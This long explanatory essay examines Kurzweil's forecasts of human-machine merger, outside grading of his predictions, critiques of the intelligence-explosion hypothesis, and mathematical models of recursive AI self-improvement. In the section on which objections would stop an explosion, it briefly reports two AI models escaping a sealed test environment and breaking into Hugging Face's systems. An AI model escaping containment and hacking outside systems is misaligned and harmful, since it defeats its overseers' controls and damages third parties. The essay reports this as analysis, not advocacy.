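Kurzweil thinks people make AI to extend their own abilities, as they made earlier tools. In his view, the many people who imagine superhuman machines as a separate population that might push humanity aside misunderstand what AI is. He already considers a phone part of its owner's mind, even though it is outside the body. An interface in the brain would remove the slow steps of typing and reading, so an answer would occur to the person who wanted it. When people tell him they would not want this, he replies that they once thought they did not want phones either.

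He also expects the change to be gradual. A patient might receive an implant to replace a lost function, and healthy people would adopt later versions because these worked better than unaided thinking. The artificial share of a person's mind would rise from nothing to almost everything, with no date on which machines took over from people. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he wrote that the resulting intelligence "will continue to represent the human civilization". He expected it to reflect people's values because they would build it into their society and themselves.

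Kurzweil dates human-level AI to 2029 and the connection of brains to the cloud to the 2030s, so machines would have several years to improve before people could merge with them. If progress in those years is as smooth as he expects, people could join late and catch up, since the cloud would give them access to the latest machines. But in an intelligence explosion of the kind Good described, the machines might be far beyond human understanding before the first nanobot entered a brain, and whether people could still join would depend on what the machines did.

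The argument also gives little reason to think the biological part would remain useful. If the artificial part has a million times the brain's capacity, the brain contributes about a millionth of the total. A machine with no brain attached would have almost exactly the same capacity and would not have to keep tissue alive. Kurzweil can answer that people want to take part, whether or not their neurons add much. That gives people a reason to merge, but it does not make those who do competitive with machines that have not merged. It also leaves open whether a person who merged would still be the same person.

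### His role at Subsense

Kurzweil has joined Subsense, a four-year-old company that wants to build part of what he predicted. Oreskovic (2026) reported in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (*Fortune*, 3 September) that the company was developing a way to put computers in the brain "by snorting nanoparticles". Subsense announced the appointment at an event at its headquarters in Palo Alto, California.

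Kurzweil, who is also a principal researcher at Google, will be a "product and vision advisor" to Subsense. According to the company, he will advise on how its technology could develop beyond its planned initial medical uses. Subsense has not yet begun trials of the product in people. Its particles are also much simpler than the robots in Kurzweil's books, because they work with hardware outside the body.

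The appointment shows which route to the brain Kurzweil finds promising, but it is not evidence that the route works. A company announcing a new adviser will naturally present his old forecasts favorably, but Tetiana Aleksandrova, who runs this one, said in the press release that some of his ideas "still belong to the future".

### How Kurzweil grades his own predictions

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) contains many predictions for 2009, 2019 and later years. Early in 2010, the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven predictions for 2009 that seemed to be wrong. Kurzweil replied that he had made 108, of which 89 were entirely correct and another 13 "essentially correct". That October he published a full review that divided the same material into 147 predictions. He counted 115 as entirely correct, 12 as essentially correct, 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong, and claimed an accuracy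 of 86 percent.

Kurzweil calls a prediction "essentially correct" if he expected it to come true within a year or a few years. He defends the category with a scene from a film he was making, in which an AI fails the Turing test, where a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, in 2029 and passes it in 2033. In that case he would lose the 20,000-dollar bet he made on the test in 2002 with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor. But Kurzweil thinks his picture of the future would still have proved right, because his critics say such things are decades or centuries away, if they ever happen.

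This is a fair reply to someone who says something will never happen, but it is less convincing from a forecaster who says that inventions fail because of bad timing. The science journalist John Rennie makes this point in *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010). Anyone who had taken the dates literally and launched a product that relied on self-driving cars or instant speech translation could have been in trouble.

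Rennie objected more strongly to the way Kurzweil reads his own words. Kurzweil had predicted that three-dimensional chips would be common by 2009, and insisted that they were. Rennie found them a niche product, and cited a market survey that projected a share of only about 6 percent outside computer memory by 2015. Kurzweil also marked as correct his prediction of displays that project images directly onto the eye, on the grounds that some existed and he had not said they would be common. *Kurzweil's predictions*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, notes that he resolved nearly every ambiguous clause in his own favour. The post leaves open whether he twisted the predictions, was misled by hindsight or had meant something other than what he wrote.

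### How volunteers graded them

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted people with no stake in the result to grade the predictions for 2009. He divided the predictions into 172 statements and asked for volunteers on LessWrong and a Reddit forum about the future. Eighteen people offered to help, and nine did. Armstrong described the method in *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details* (2013). Each volunteer received the statements in a different random order and rated as many as they liked on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. They made 531 ratings.

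Some rules favoured Kurzweil. The volunteers allowed him two extra years, counting a statement as true if it held by 2011, and did not mark him down for trivial predictions. Other rules were strict. The volunteers were not to give an ambiguous statement the benefit of the doubt, and had to ask whether someone who believed it in 1999 could have profited from it.

Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil: the results*, reported that 42 percent of the ratings were true or weakly true and 46 percent false or weakly false. A separate group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, gave harsher ratings. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster "with very poor self-assessment".

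In 2020, Armstrong repeated the exercise with the predictions for 2019, which he split into 105 statements. The 34 volunteers made more than 3,000 ratings, judging the predictions against the world before the pandemic moved many classes and meetings online. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reported that the grades were much worse, with 52 percent false and only 12 percent true without qualification.

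| Graders | Predictions for | Number of statements | True or nearly true | Partly true or undecided | False or mostly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 171 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

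The rows do not measure quite the same thing, and readers of Armstrong's results argued about how much this matters. If one failed technology appears in four linked statements, a grader who counts them separately records four errors instead of one. Splitting a prediction can also help Kurzweil. He predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the long-distance part false and the local part true, which earned Kurzweil a point for predicting that something would stay the same. Other readers suggested that the volunteers might not have known about new products that Kurzweil, who follows technology closely, had seen.

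Nobody has a good baseline for comparison either. Armstrong thought even 30 percent was far better than chance, because many of the statements were quite specific, but he admitted that this was a subjective impression. Luu arrived at only 7 percent when he graded a Wikipedia list that an admirer of Kurzweil had cited in support of Kurzweil's 86 percent. The choice of statements and the grading rules evidently make a large difference, but none of these outside graders came near Kurzweil's own figure.

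Kurzweil's predictions were also more accurate on some subjects than others. Every volunteer who rated them agreed that five of the statements for 2019 were false. These concerned virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images so convincing that the other person seems to be in the room. One reader of Armstrong's results thought that Kurzweil had done much better on software than on hardware and biology. Kurzweil had expected neural networks to be widely used, for example, but he had also expected nanotube chips to be common by 2019, and they were not even close in 2020. This judgement is informal, but it makes his record weaker evidence for the merger, which requires new hardware and a great deal of progress in biology.

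Some of Kurzweil's defenders think he is right about what will happen and wrong only about when. Armstrong suggested grading his predictions for 2019 again in 2029, in case he is ten years too early, and in 2039, in case he expects everything to happen twice as fast as it does. In 2014, Kurzweil predicted that brains would connect to the cloud in about 2034. On the same assumptions, that would happen in about 2044 or 2054.

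### Computers in clothing and bodies

The predictions closest to the merger concern computers moving from the desk to the body. Kurzweil wrote in 1999 that by 2009 personal computers would be common in clothing and in jewellery such as wristwatches, rings and earrings. He marked this prediction correct, citing phones in shirt pockets, music players clipped to sleeves, health monitors woven into underwear and a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. The health monitors are a good example, but a phone carried in a pocket is not part of the clothing.

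He had also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies, linked by a "body LAN" (a local network). He marked this "essentially correct", counting the printer and notebook computer of an imagined person at a desk. He also counted each processor core as a computer, and said that chips with several cores would soon take the total past a dozen. Rennie asked how many people had a dozen computers on them, and how many of those devices were networked beyond a phone and its wireless earpiece.

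At the TED conference in February 2005, Kurzweil went further and said that "by 2010 computers will disappear" into clothing and the environment, with images written directly onto the retina. Taken literally, this prediction was wrong. It could also mean that phones and other small devices would do much of the work of computers, but Rennie pointed out that such devices were already on sale in 2005, so in that sense Kurzweil was predicting something that had already happened.

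Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 computers would be largely invisible and built into walls, furniture, clothing, jewellery and bodies. By then, millions of people wore a computer on the wrist, about ten years later than he had first predicted, but most people still did their computing on phones and laptops in plain view. The computers inside bodies were medical devices such as pacemakers and cochlear implants, which surgeons were already implanting when he wrote the book. His record therefore gives some support to the claim that computers move closer to the body, though later than he expects. He has not yet correctly predicted a new kind of computer inside the body.

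### Which dated claims remain open

The table lists the main dates Kurzweil gave for steps toward merger in his books, essays and talks, and the status of each prediction in October 2026.

| Date | Prediction | Status |
|---|---|---|
| About 2020 | A thousand dollars buys the computing power of one brain | Missed on his 2005 estimate of the brain |
| 2020s | Nanobots deliver nutrients directly to the blood | Open until the end of 2029, but no such device exists |
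| 2020s | Nanobots scan the brain from inside | Open until the end of 2029, but no such device exists |
| 2029 | A computer passes the Turing test under the rules of the bet with Kapor | Open |
| Early 2030s | Machine computing exceeds the capacity of all human brains | Open |
| 2030s | Nanobots connect the neocortex to the cloud | Open |
| 2040 | The technology exists to upload a brain | Open |
| 2045 | Singularity, with human intelligence expanded a million times | Open |

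Kurzweil's prediction for 2029 now looks much more plausible than his predictions about nanobots. When Rennie wrote in 2010, neuroscientists and AI researchers were calling it highly unrealistic, but progress in AI has since made it look far less so. There has been no comparable progress on robots in the bloodstream. If the 2029 prediction came true, it would therefore be good evidence for Kurzweil's view of AI but weak evidence that people will merge with computers.

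The predicted date for nanobots also kept moving later for years. In 2003, Kurzweil thought "nanobots" would be the word of the day in another couple of decades. O'Keefe (2007), in *The smartest (or the nuttiest) futurist on earth*, described brain-enhancing robots in the blood as a couple of decades off, and in 2014 Kurzweil put them 20 years ahead. Since then he has kept to the 2030s.

Kurzweil has pushed back his forecasts of life expectancy in a similar way. In 2001, he wrote that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to human life expectancy every year, so that people could in effect outrun ageing. By 2016, as Luu notes, he had moved the date to 2029, a delay of 18 years in 15 years. Kurzweil has described present-day medicine as a bridge to biotechnology, and biotechnology as a bridge to nanotechnology. He was born in 1948 and would be 97 in 2045, so he may need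 these advances to live long enough to take part in the merger he predicts.

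## The case that progress will slow instead

An intelligence explosion requires large gains to continue through many rounds of self-improvement, and critics have several reasons to expect the gains to shrink. David Thorstad makes the most detailed case. Earlier critics mostly argued that general intelligence is a confused idea, or that machines will not come near the human level soon. Thorstad assumes for the sake of argument that the idea makes sense and that machines may approach human intelligence, and disputes only the growth that is supposed to follow. He thinks supporters have not given good enough reasons to expect an explosion, though he does not call one physically impossible.

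### The burden of proof

Thorstad calls a claim extraordinary if it is improbable before anyone considers the specific evidence for it. He thinks the singularity hypothesis qualifies because growth would have to stay very fast while intelligence rose by several orders of magnitude, and many things that grow quickly slow down long before that. Supporters therefore have to show that such growth is likely, not just possible.

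The world economy has grown more slowly since the 1970s than it did in the 1960s. A reader commenting on *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that if growth has accelerated for most of history, it is not extraordinary to expect further acceleration. The reader cited David Roodman (2020), who fitted a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date to the world economy's long-run growth. But world population followed a similar curve until its growth slowed.

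Economists disagree about what past growth implies. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, reviews their work. William Nordhaus tested economic data for signs of an approaching acceleration and concluded that growth of 20 percent a year was at least a century away. Anders Sandberg found that several growth models predict extremely rapid growth if mental labour becomes cheap to copy. Nordhaus's data are weak evidence about that scenario because they come from an economy in which workers could not be copied.

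The burden on supporters also depends on how long the growth has to last. One reader of the forum post asked why a few days of explosive growth would not be enough. Thorstad answered that a short acceleration produces growth like the rise in population between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but hardly comparable to falling into a black hole. The reader replied that the break comes when people stop being the most intelligent agents and lose control of their future, whatever growth follows. On that view, supporters need to defend much less growth than Thorstad asks.

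### Good ideas become harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked. The easiest discoveries are made first, and later ones take more work. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty drugs that US regulators approved. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 percent.

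His most relevant example comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020). The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years between 1971 and 2014, but by the end each doubling took eighteen times as much research as at the start. The industry kept up the pace by spending far more and hiring far more people.

Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with machines would not solve this problem, because the remaining discoveries are themselves harder to make. A machine could hold more of a field's existing knowledge in memory, which would remove one cause of the slowdown. But it would still make the easy discoveries first, and even a small increase in difficulty each round becomes large over many rounds.

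The best answer is that even if ideas get harder to find, research output could grow faster than the difficulty. The reader who had cited Roodman also noted that many coherent models allow this. In Bloom and colleagues' figures, the research needed for each doubling rose eighteen-fold over about 21 doublings, or roughly 14 percent each time. If the researchers were programs running on the chips, each doubling could make them up to twice as productive. In the series that Yudkowsky described in 1996, progress keeps accelerating unless the work at least doubles each time. Diminishing returns as mild as those in the chip industry would therefore stop the loop on their own only if twice the hardware gave less than about 14 percent more research.

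Other problems may get harder much faster. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor 40 percent more intelligent than itself. That successor could improve on itself by only 19 percent, and intelligence would level off at about twice that of the first AI.

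This ceiling assumes that each AI has the same amount of time and must design its successor from scratch. If it could start from its own design and do only the additional work, intelligence would rise by the same amount every year. That would still not be an explosion, but the machines would eventually reach any level that physics allows.

### Bottlenecks and physical limits

Even if most of the work of improving AI became much faster, the rest could limit progress, a point Thorstad takes from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If engineers could make nine-tenths of a computation instantaneous but not speed up the rest, the whole computation would run only ten times as fast. Better AI also depends on mines, chip factories and power stations, and Thorstad finds it implausible that people or machines could make all of these thousands of times more efficient overnight.

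*Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) applies similar reasoning to Bostrom's formula. A machine can improve its algorithms by thinking, but it has to get hardware and data from outside, probably at a rising cost. The paper argues that better algorithms alone could not produce an explosion, so recalcitrance would rise as the machine grew more intelligent, though it does not present this as decisive. Developers have since found ways to reach the same performance with much less computing power, which weakens the claim about algorithms, but they still need a lot of hardware to find such improvements.

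A bottleneck limits the speed-up but does not necessarily make it small. Even if AI research were limited to a tenfold speed-up, a decade of progress would take one year. Thorstad writes both that a bottleneck would slow an explosion and that a single one would be enough to halt it. The computation example supports only the weaker claim, because a process that waits for its slowest step still moves at the speed of that step. Estimating how much of AI research would have to wait for hardware requires numerical models.

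Thorstad also supports his argument from physical limits with evidence from the chip industry. Chips that hold more transistors need more energy and are harder to cool, new factories cost billions of dollars, and the smallest transistors were already only about ten atoms across. He expects any other path to better AI to run into similar limits. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* argues more broadly that every self-reinforcing process in the Earth's history has so far reached some limit, or the planet would not still exist in its present form.

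A physical limit rules out an intelligence explosion only if it lies near the human level, and neither Thorstad nor the post gives a reason to think it does. A chemical explosion also has a limit, because it stops when the fuel runs out, but it may destroy a building first. Thorstad makes a stronger point when he says that growth would slow while engineers looked for a way around each limit.

*Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (2025) tries to detect such a slowdown in the data. It models the history of AI as a sum of S-curves, fits the model to historical statistics and to a collection of research papers, and concludes that a singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future. Kurzweil accepts the S-curves but expects a new one to follow each old one. We can't tell from a model fitted to past curves whether there will be another. The number of papers also measures research activity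 better than it measures machine capability.

### More hardware without proportionate gains

Thorstad's remaining objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues (2022) of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and underground oil modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially but performance improved only linearly. The number of transistors in the best circuits grew from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown at the same rate, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, which Thorstad expects many readers to find implausible.

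Whether a gain looks linear can depend on the unit. Chess and Go programs are rated on the Elo scale, where a gain of 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by about ten. A linear rise in the rating is therefore an exponential rise in the odds, and neither number is obviously the right measure of intelligence. This ambiguity weakens Thorstad's evidence, but it supports his demand that anyone who predicts a thousandfold rise in intelligence should say what would rise a thousandfold.

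Thorstad also invited his opponents to name a plausible measure that does grow exponentially. In March 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published a candidate. It measures how long a task takes humans, and finds the length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. This is one answer to his challenge, but it does not show that ability grows in proportion to hardware, because developers increased the computing power of their largest training runs even faster.

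More hardware can also run more AI researchers without making any of them more intelligent. The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, rely on this possibility in a paper replying to the sceptics. When Kirk-Giannini presented the paper in a forum post, *Rebooting the singularity*, a reader objected that a thousand copies of one AI are not a thousand different colleagues. Kirk-Giannini replied with the example of copying Ava, a talented engineer at a top laboratory. He argued that the copies would start with the same ideas but could learn new ones, while a company hiring a thousand more people would soon run out of candidates as good as Ava.

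The reader accepted that a few Avas would be useful, but thought a company made up entirely of them would share all her blind spots. This is a good reason to doubt that doubling the copies would double research output. But on Bloom and colleagues' figures, output would have to rise by only 14 percent per doubling to keep up with the growing difficulty of making chips, so the copies could manage this even if they were much less useful than new colleagues.

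### The objections to Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad also examines the evidence that Chalmers and Bostrom offer for sustained growth. Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still available. It may show that the thesis was true then, but an explosion requires it to stay true through many later rounds of improvement.

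He adds that the example confuses intelligence with skill at design. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer. Chalmers can reply that his argument needs only design skill, since each machine has to pass on only that. But then the gap between Turing and an average person no longer looks small, and it is not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything.

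In 2025, Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write programs and automatic tests select the best ones. It found a faster way to do part of the computation for training Gemini, Google's family of language models, which shortened the training by about 1 percent. AlphaEvolve used Gemini models, so this was a small case of AI helping to make its successors. The result resolves Thorstad's doubt about whether machines can design, but one gain of 1 percent is little evidence of whether the next would be as large.

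Bostrom's fastest scenario requires recalcitrance, the difficulty of each further improvement, to fall as intelligence rises. To support this, he supposes that a system's capacity doubles every 18 months, roughly as hardware and software together have done, while people put constant effort into improving it. Once its capacity has doubled, the system gains twice as much each month for the same effort, so its recalcitrance must have halved.

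Thorstad thinks both assumptions are historically inaccurate. Hardware doubled regularly, but intelligence did not double with it, and the effort was far from constant. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising.

The eighteen-fold increase in research does not establish this on its own. Recalcitrance is the effort per unit of improvement, but Bloom and colleagues measured the effort per doubling. Each doubling adds twice as many transistors as the last, and between 1971 and 2014 the number added to a chip by a doubling grew by a factor of about three million. The research needed for each additional transistor therefore fell by a factor of more than a hundred thousand, much as Bostrom assumed. Thorstad's objection depends on his other point, that intelligence lags far behind hardware.

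He is more persuasive about Bostrom's other reasons for low recalcitrance, most of which describe improvements that might well happen but need not be large or lasting. For example, a machine could read the whole Library of Congress, but humanity already has that knowledge, and it "has only taken us so far". No single person has read it all, so a machine might find connections that everyone had missed, but that is far from showing that reading would make it superintelligent.

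### The complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves criticized Kurzweil's dates. They accepted that a singularity might happen one day but expected it to take a very long time. According to AI Impacts' outline of their argument, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, human-level AI requires software as well as hardware, and people could get the software by understanding the brain in detail, finding a way to duplicate brains, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought none of these likely by 2045.

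They called the main obstacle the "complexity brake". The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their explanation that the closer scientists look at the brain, the more variation they find, so understanding it "is getting harder as we learn more". Faster computers don't remove this obstacle, because each discovery gives scientists more to explain.

Kurzweil replied within days in *Kurzweil Responds* (2011), complaining that Allen seemed not to have read *The Singularity Is Near* and had cited only an essay from 2001. He also denied that software improves slowly, citing a benchmark problem in production planning that computers could solve 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

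Kurzweil's main answer was that the brain's design is much simpler than the brain itself. The design is in the genome, which contains a lot of repetition. In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, he put the genome's compressed size at 30 to 100 million bytes, which is smaller than many computer programs. The brain looks enormously complex because development applies the same instructions over and over.

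The year before, Freethought Blogs' *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010) had criticized this argument, comparing it to counting the transistors in a processor and concluding that operating systems, games and word processors must all be simple. A growing brain takes in information at every stage, from the chemistry of the embryo to the person's experience, so the size of the genome does not limit the brain's complexity. This is a good objection to the claim that the brain will be easy to understand, but a weaker one to the claim that a short set of instructions could produce something intelligent, since Kurzweil expected AI systems to learn from experience too.

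Kurzweil's favourite precedent is the Human Genome Project. Halfway through its schedule, the project had sequenced about 1 percent of the genome, but it finished on time because seven more doublings were enough. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) answers that the last 10 percent of the genome was no harder to sequence than the first. In brain science, each new piece of understanding may be harder to get than the one before, which could cancel out the exponential improvement in instruments.

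AI has since advanced through language models, without much help from brain science. Developers write a fairly short training program, and the model acquires its complexity from data. Nobody fully understands the billions of numbers that result. The complexity brake has therefore done little to slow AI, and Allen and Greaves were wrong to expect the same kind of obstacle when people build a mind from scratch. Their argument is stronger against merging computers with the brain, because a device that adds thoughts to a person's brain has to exchange signals with that particular brain. Its designers can't avoid the brain's complexity by building something different.

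### Which objections would stop an explosion

Some of these objections would prevent an explosion, while others would only delay it or limit its size.

| Objection | Effect on an explosion if the objection is correct |
|---|---|
| Extraordinary claims need strong evidence | None, but people should be less confident that one will happen |
| Ideas become harder to find | Stops it if difficulty grows faster than research output, otherwise delays it |
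| Bottlenecks | Limit its speed |
| Physical constraints | Limit how far it can go, and may slow it on the way |
| Intelligence lags behind hardware | Slows it, and could stop it if ideas also become much harder to find |
| Complexity brake | Delays its start, if AI depends on understanding the brain |

The outcome therefore depends mostly on how much more research a better AI system can do and how much harder the next improvement is. AI results since 2024 are relevant when they bear on either of these. AlphaEvolve's 1 percent does, but impressive performance at other tasks may not. The University of Sydney's *Experts say we are not yet in the AI singularity* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models escaped a sealed test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident showed alarming skill at hacking, but it did not show that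 either model could build a better successor.

The record up to late 2025 gave sceptics some support. El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, found no system that had kept improving itself without people. In experiments, gains were typically modest and levelled off after one or two cycles, and human researchers had invented every major new design. He also reported that yearly spending on AI research and development rose from 52 billion dollars in 2020 to a projected 250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

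The test scores are weak evidence of a slowdown. No model can score above 100 percent on MMLU, and the best were already close to 90 by 2024, so the gains had to shrink. His observation that people still directed the research was stronger when he made it. AI companies have since reported that their systems do a growing share of this work, although that does not show that progress would keep accelerating without more people and hardware.

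A model also does not improve just because it trains on its own output. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) points out that the effect of such training may be useful, neutral or destructive. Something has to separate good output from bad. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer, and since 2024 developers have used such checks to train models that reason much better in those fields. Judging a new research idea is harder and may take an expensive experiment, so this method does not yet remove the bottleneck in AI research.

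Recent philosophical replies to Thorstad mostly defend something less dramatic than Good's explosion. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* accepts that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but maintains that recursive self-improvement could still change AI capabilities quickly and in ways that matter for safety. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson similarly separate a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one, which they consider much easier to defend and nearly as worrying. They also defend the strong version with estimates of how fast machine learning improves. A reader found mistakes in those estimates, including a misplaced decimal point, and Kirk-Giannini agreed to correct them.

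Thorstad allows that AI could improve quickly for a while. He argues that slower growth would give people more time to react and rival AI projects more time to catch up, making a single machine less likely to dominate the world. This is reasonable if growth is spread over decades. It is less reassuring if bottlenecks cap the speed-up at tenfold, because AI would then make twenty years of progress at today's pace while a government spent two years passing a law, and the law would be written for outdated systems.

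## Whether the self-improvement loop can sustain itself

Better AI systems speed up AI research, but each advance also leaves harder problems behind. Economists and computer scientists often combine these two effects in one equation:

dA/dt = k × A^r

Here A is a measure of AI capability, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent r determines the kind of growth. If doubling A doubles the speed of progress, r is 1. If the speed more than doubles, r is above 1, and if it less than doubles, r is below 1.

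### What the exponent means

Each doubling of A adds twice as much as the one before, so progress has to be twice as fast each time for the doublings to take equally long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the last. The table shows the results if the first doubling takes a year.

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Years until A is 1,024 times as large | Years until A is infinite |
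|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times as long | 1,023 | never |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as long | 75 | never |
| 1 | the same | 10 | never |
| 1.1 | 0.93 times as long | 7.5 | 14.9 |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times as long | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| 2 | half as long | 1.998 | 2 |

Bostrom's three cases, in which recalcitrance rises, stays constant or falls as intelligence grows, correspond to r values of 0, 1 and 2. Near 1, a small difference in r changes the outcome. The percentage growth rate falls for ever if r is 0.9, but rises until the equation breaks down if r is 1.1. No existing measure of AI capability is precise enough to distinguish these two values.

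The economist Charles Jones built a model of research that gives r a more concrete meaning. In his model, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles their output, because some of them duplicate each other's work. Discoveries also get harder as a field advances. With a fixed number of human researchers, r is therefore below 1. But if the researchers are programs, more efficient AI lets a laboratory run more of them on the same hardware, and Ord shows that the exponent becomes

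r = 1 + λ − β

where λ measures how much extra researchers help and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. The loop accelerates if λ is larger than β. Suppose that doubling the researchers raises their output by 62 percent (λ = 0.7), and that each doubling of efficiency makes the next percentage gain 41 percent harder (β = 0.5). Then r is 1.2, and the percentage growth rate rises by about 15 percent with every doubling.

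In this version, A measures how efficiently AI uses computing power. The amount of AI labour explodes, even if the AI does not become more intelligent. Ord regards this as a lower bound, because the programs could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### Kurzweil's equation

Kurzweil preferred another form when he discussed the mathematics of the singularity with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec in 2003:

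dA/dt = k × A × log A

Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each one becomes slightly more productive as A grows because they learn from one another. If each researcher's productivity is proportional to the logarithm of A, their combined output is proportional to A log A.

A quantity that grows doubly exponentially squares itself at regular intervals. Starting from 2, it goes to 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and then more than four billion. Kurzweil claims to find this kind of growth in the history of computing. His equation for it gives a finite value for every date, and he chose it partly for that reason, since he found it hard to explain how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

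We can find out whether a curve reaches infinity in finite time by adding up the time it spends on each small step upward. The faster A is growing, the less time each step takes. If A grows at a speed f(A), the total time is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level to infinity. This total is finite when f(A) is A^r with r above 1. It is infinite when f(A) is A log A, but finite when f(A) is A(log A)^2.

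Very few equations of this kind fall between exponential and singular growth. Even with r at 1.01, the quantity becomes infinite after about 145 times as long as its first doubling took. But the total time to reach infinity depends on every level of A, including levels that no one has reached, so past data can't show which kind of growth is under way. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after. This looks explosive, but the measure would never reach infinity if the pattern continued.

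### Why the generation time matters

These equations treat improvement as continuous, as if every small gain immediately helped to produce the next. In practice, a laboratory has to design, train and test a system before it can use that system for research. Ord therefore models the loop as a series of rounds, each with its own generation time. He finds that A reaches infinity only under two conditions:

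- The generation times must shrink so quickly that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time.
- The gains must add up to an unlimited total, although each one may be smaller than the last.

A large gain per round cannot make up for rounds that shorten too slowly. If the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/3 years and so on, their total length has no limit, so A stays finite at every date even if it multiplies by a huge factor in every round. If the *n*th round instead takes 1/*n*^1.01 years, which is barely shorter, the total is finite, and gains of only 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on would make A grow without limit within that time.

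Yudkowsky's series, in which faster computers speed up their own designers and the doublings take 2, 1, 0.5 years and so on, meets both conditions. But suppose no doubling can take less than three months, because engineers still have to manufacture and test the chips. The table compares the computers' speed with and without this minimum.

| Years since the researchers became programs | Speed with no floor | Speed with a three-month floor | Speed at the original pace |
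|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 | 3.7 |
| 4 | infinite | 32 | 4 |
| 5 | no value | 512 | 5.7 |
| 6 | no value | 8,192 | 8 |
| 7.75 | no value | 1,048,576 | 14.7 |

The floor has no effect until the fifth doubling. From then on, growth is exponential, with speed rising sixteenfold every year. Speed no longer becomes infinite, but the computers still become a million times as fast in less than eight years, compared with forty at the original pace. A floor under the generation time is therefore a strong objection to singular growth but a weak one to an intelligence explosion. Growth could even stay super-exponential if the gain per round kept rising, although it could not become infinite.

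Ord thinks a floor of this kind is very likely. An AI system can take just seconds to redesign the software that connects a model to its tools, but training a better model takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the whole, so they soon run out of useful changes unless the slower ones advance too.

He thinks an explosion might therefore pass through several phases. Progress would start at the pace of human research, speed up as AI shortened the generation time, continue as a much faster exponential, and level off near some limit. That limit could be well below perfect intelligence. It might come from the design of neural networks, for example, or from a lack of data about things people rarely write down.

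The meaning of A also matters. METR measures the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, and that length could become infinite without anything strange happening. The system would then do the kinds of task in METR's tests with perfect reliability, but it might still lack creativity or learn slowly from new experience.

### When one improvement pays for the next

If AI progress never becomes infinite, the practical question is whether it can speed up without more human labour or computing hardware. Economists call this self-sustaining acceleration. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) derive a condition for it and try to estimate the quantities involved. Tom Cunningham works at METR, and most of his co-authors are academic economists.

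Their main loop has three links. Better algorithms make AI more capable on the same hardware, more capable AI adds to the research effort, and more research produces better algorithms. They describe each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in the output when the input rises by 1 percent. They multiply the elasticities along a loop to find its strength.

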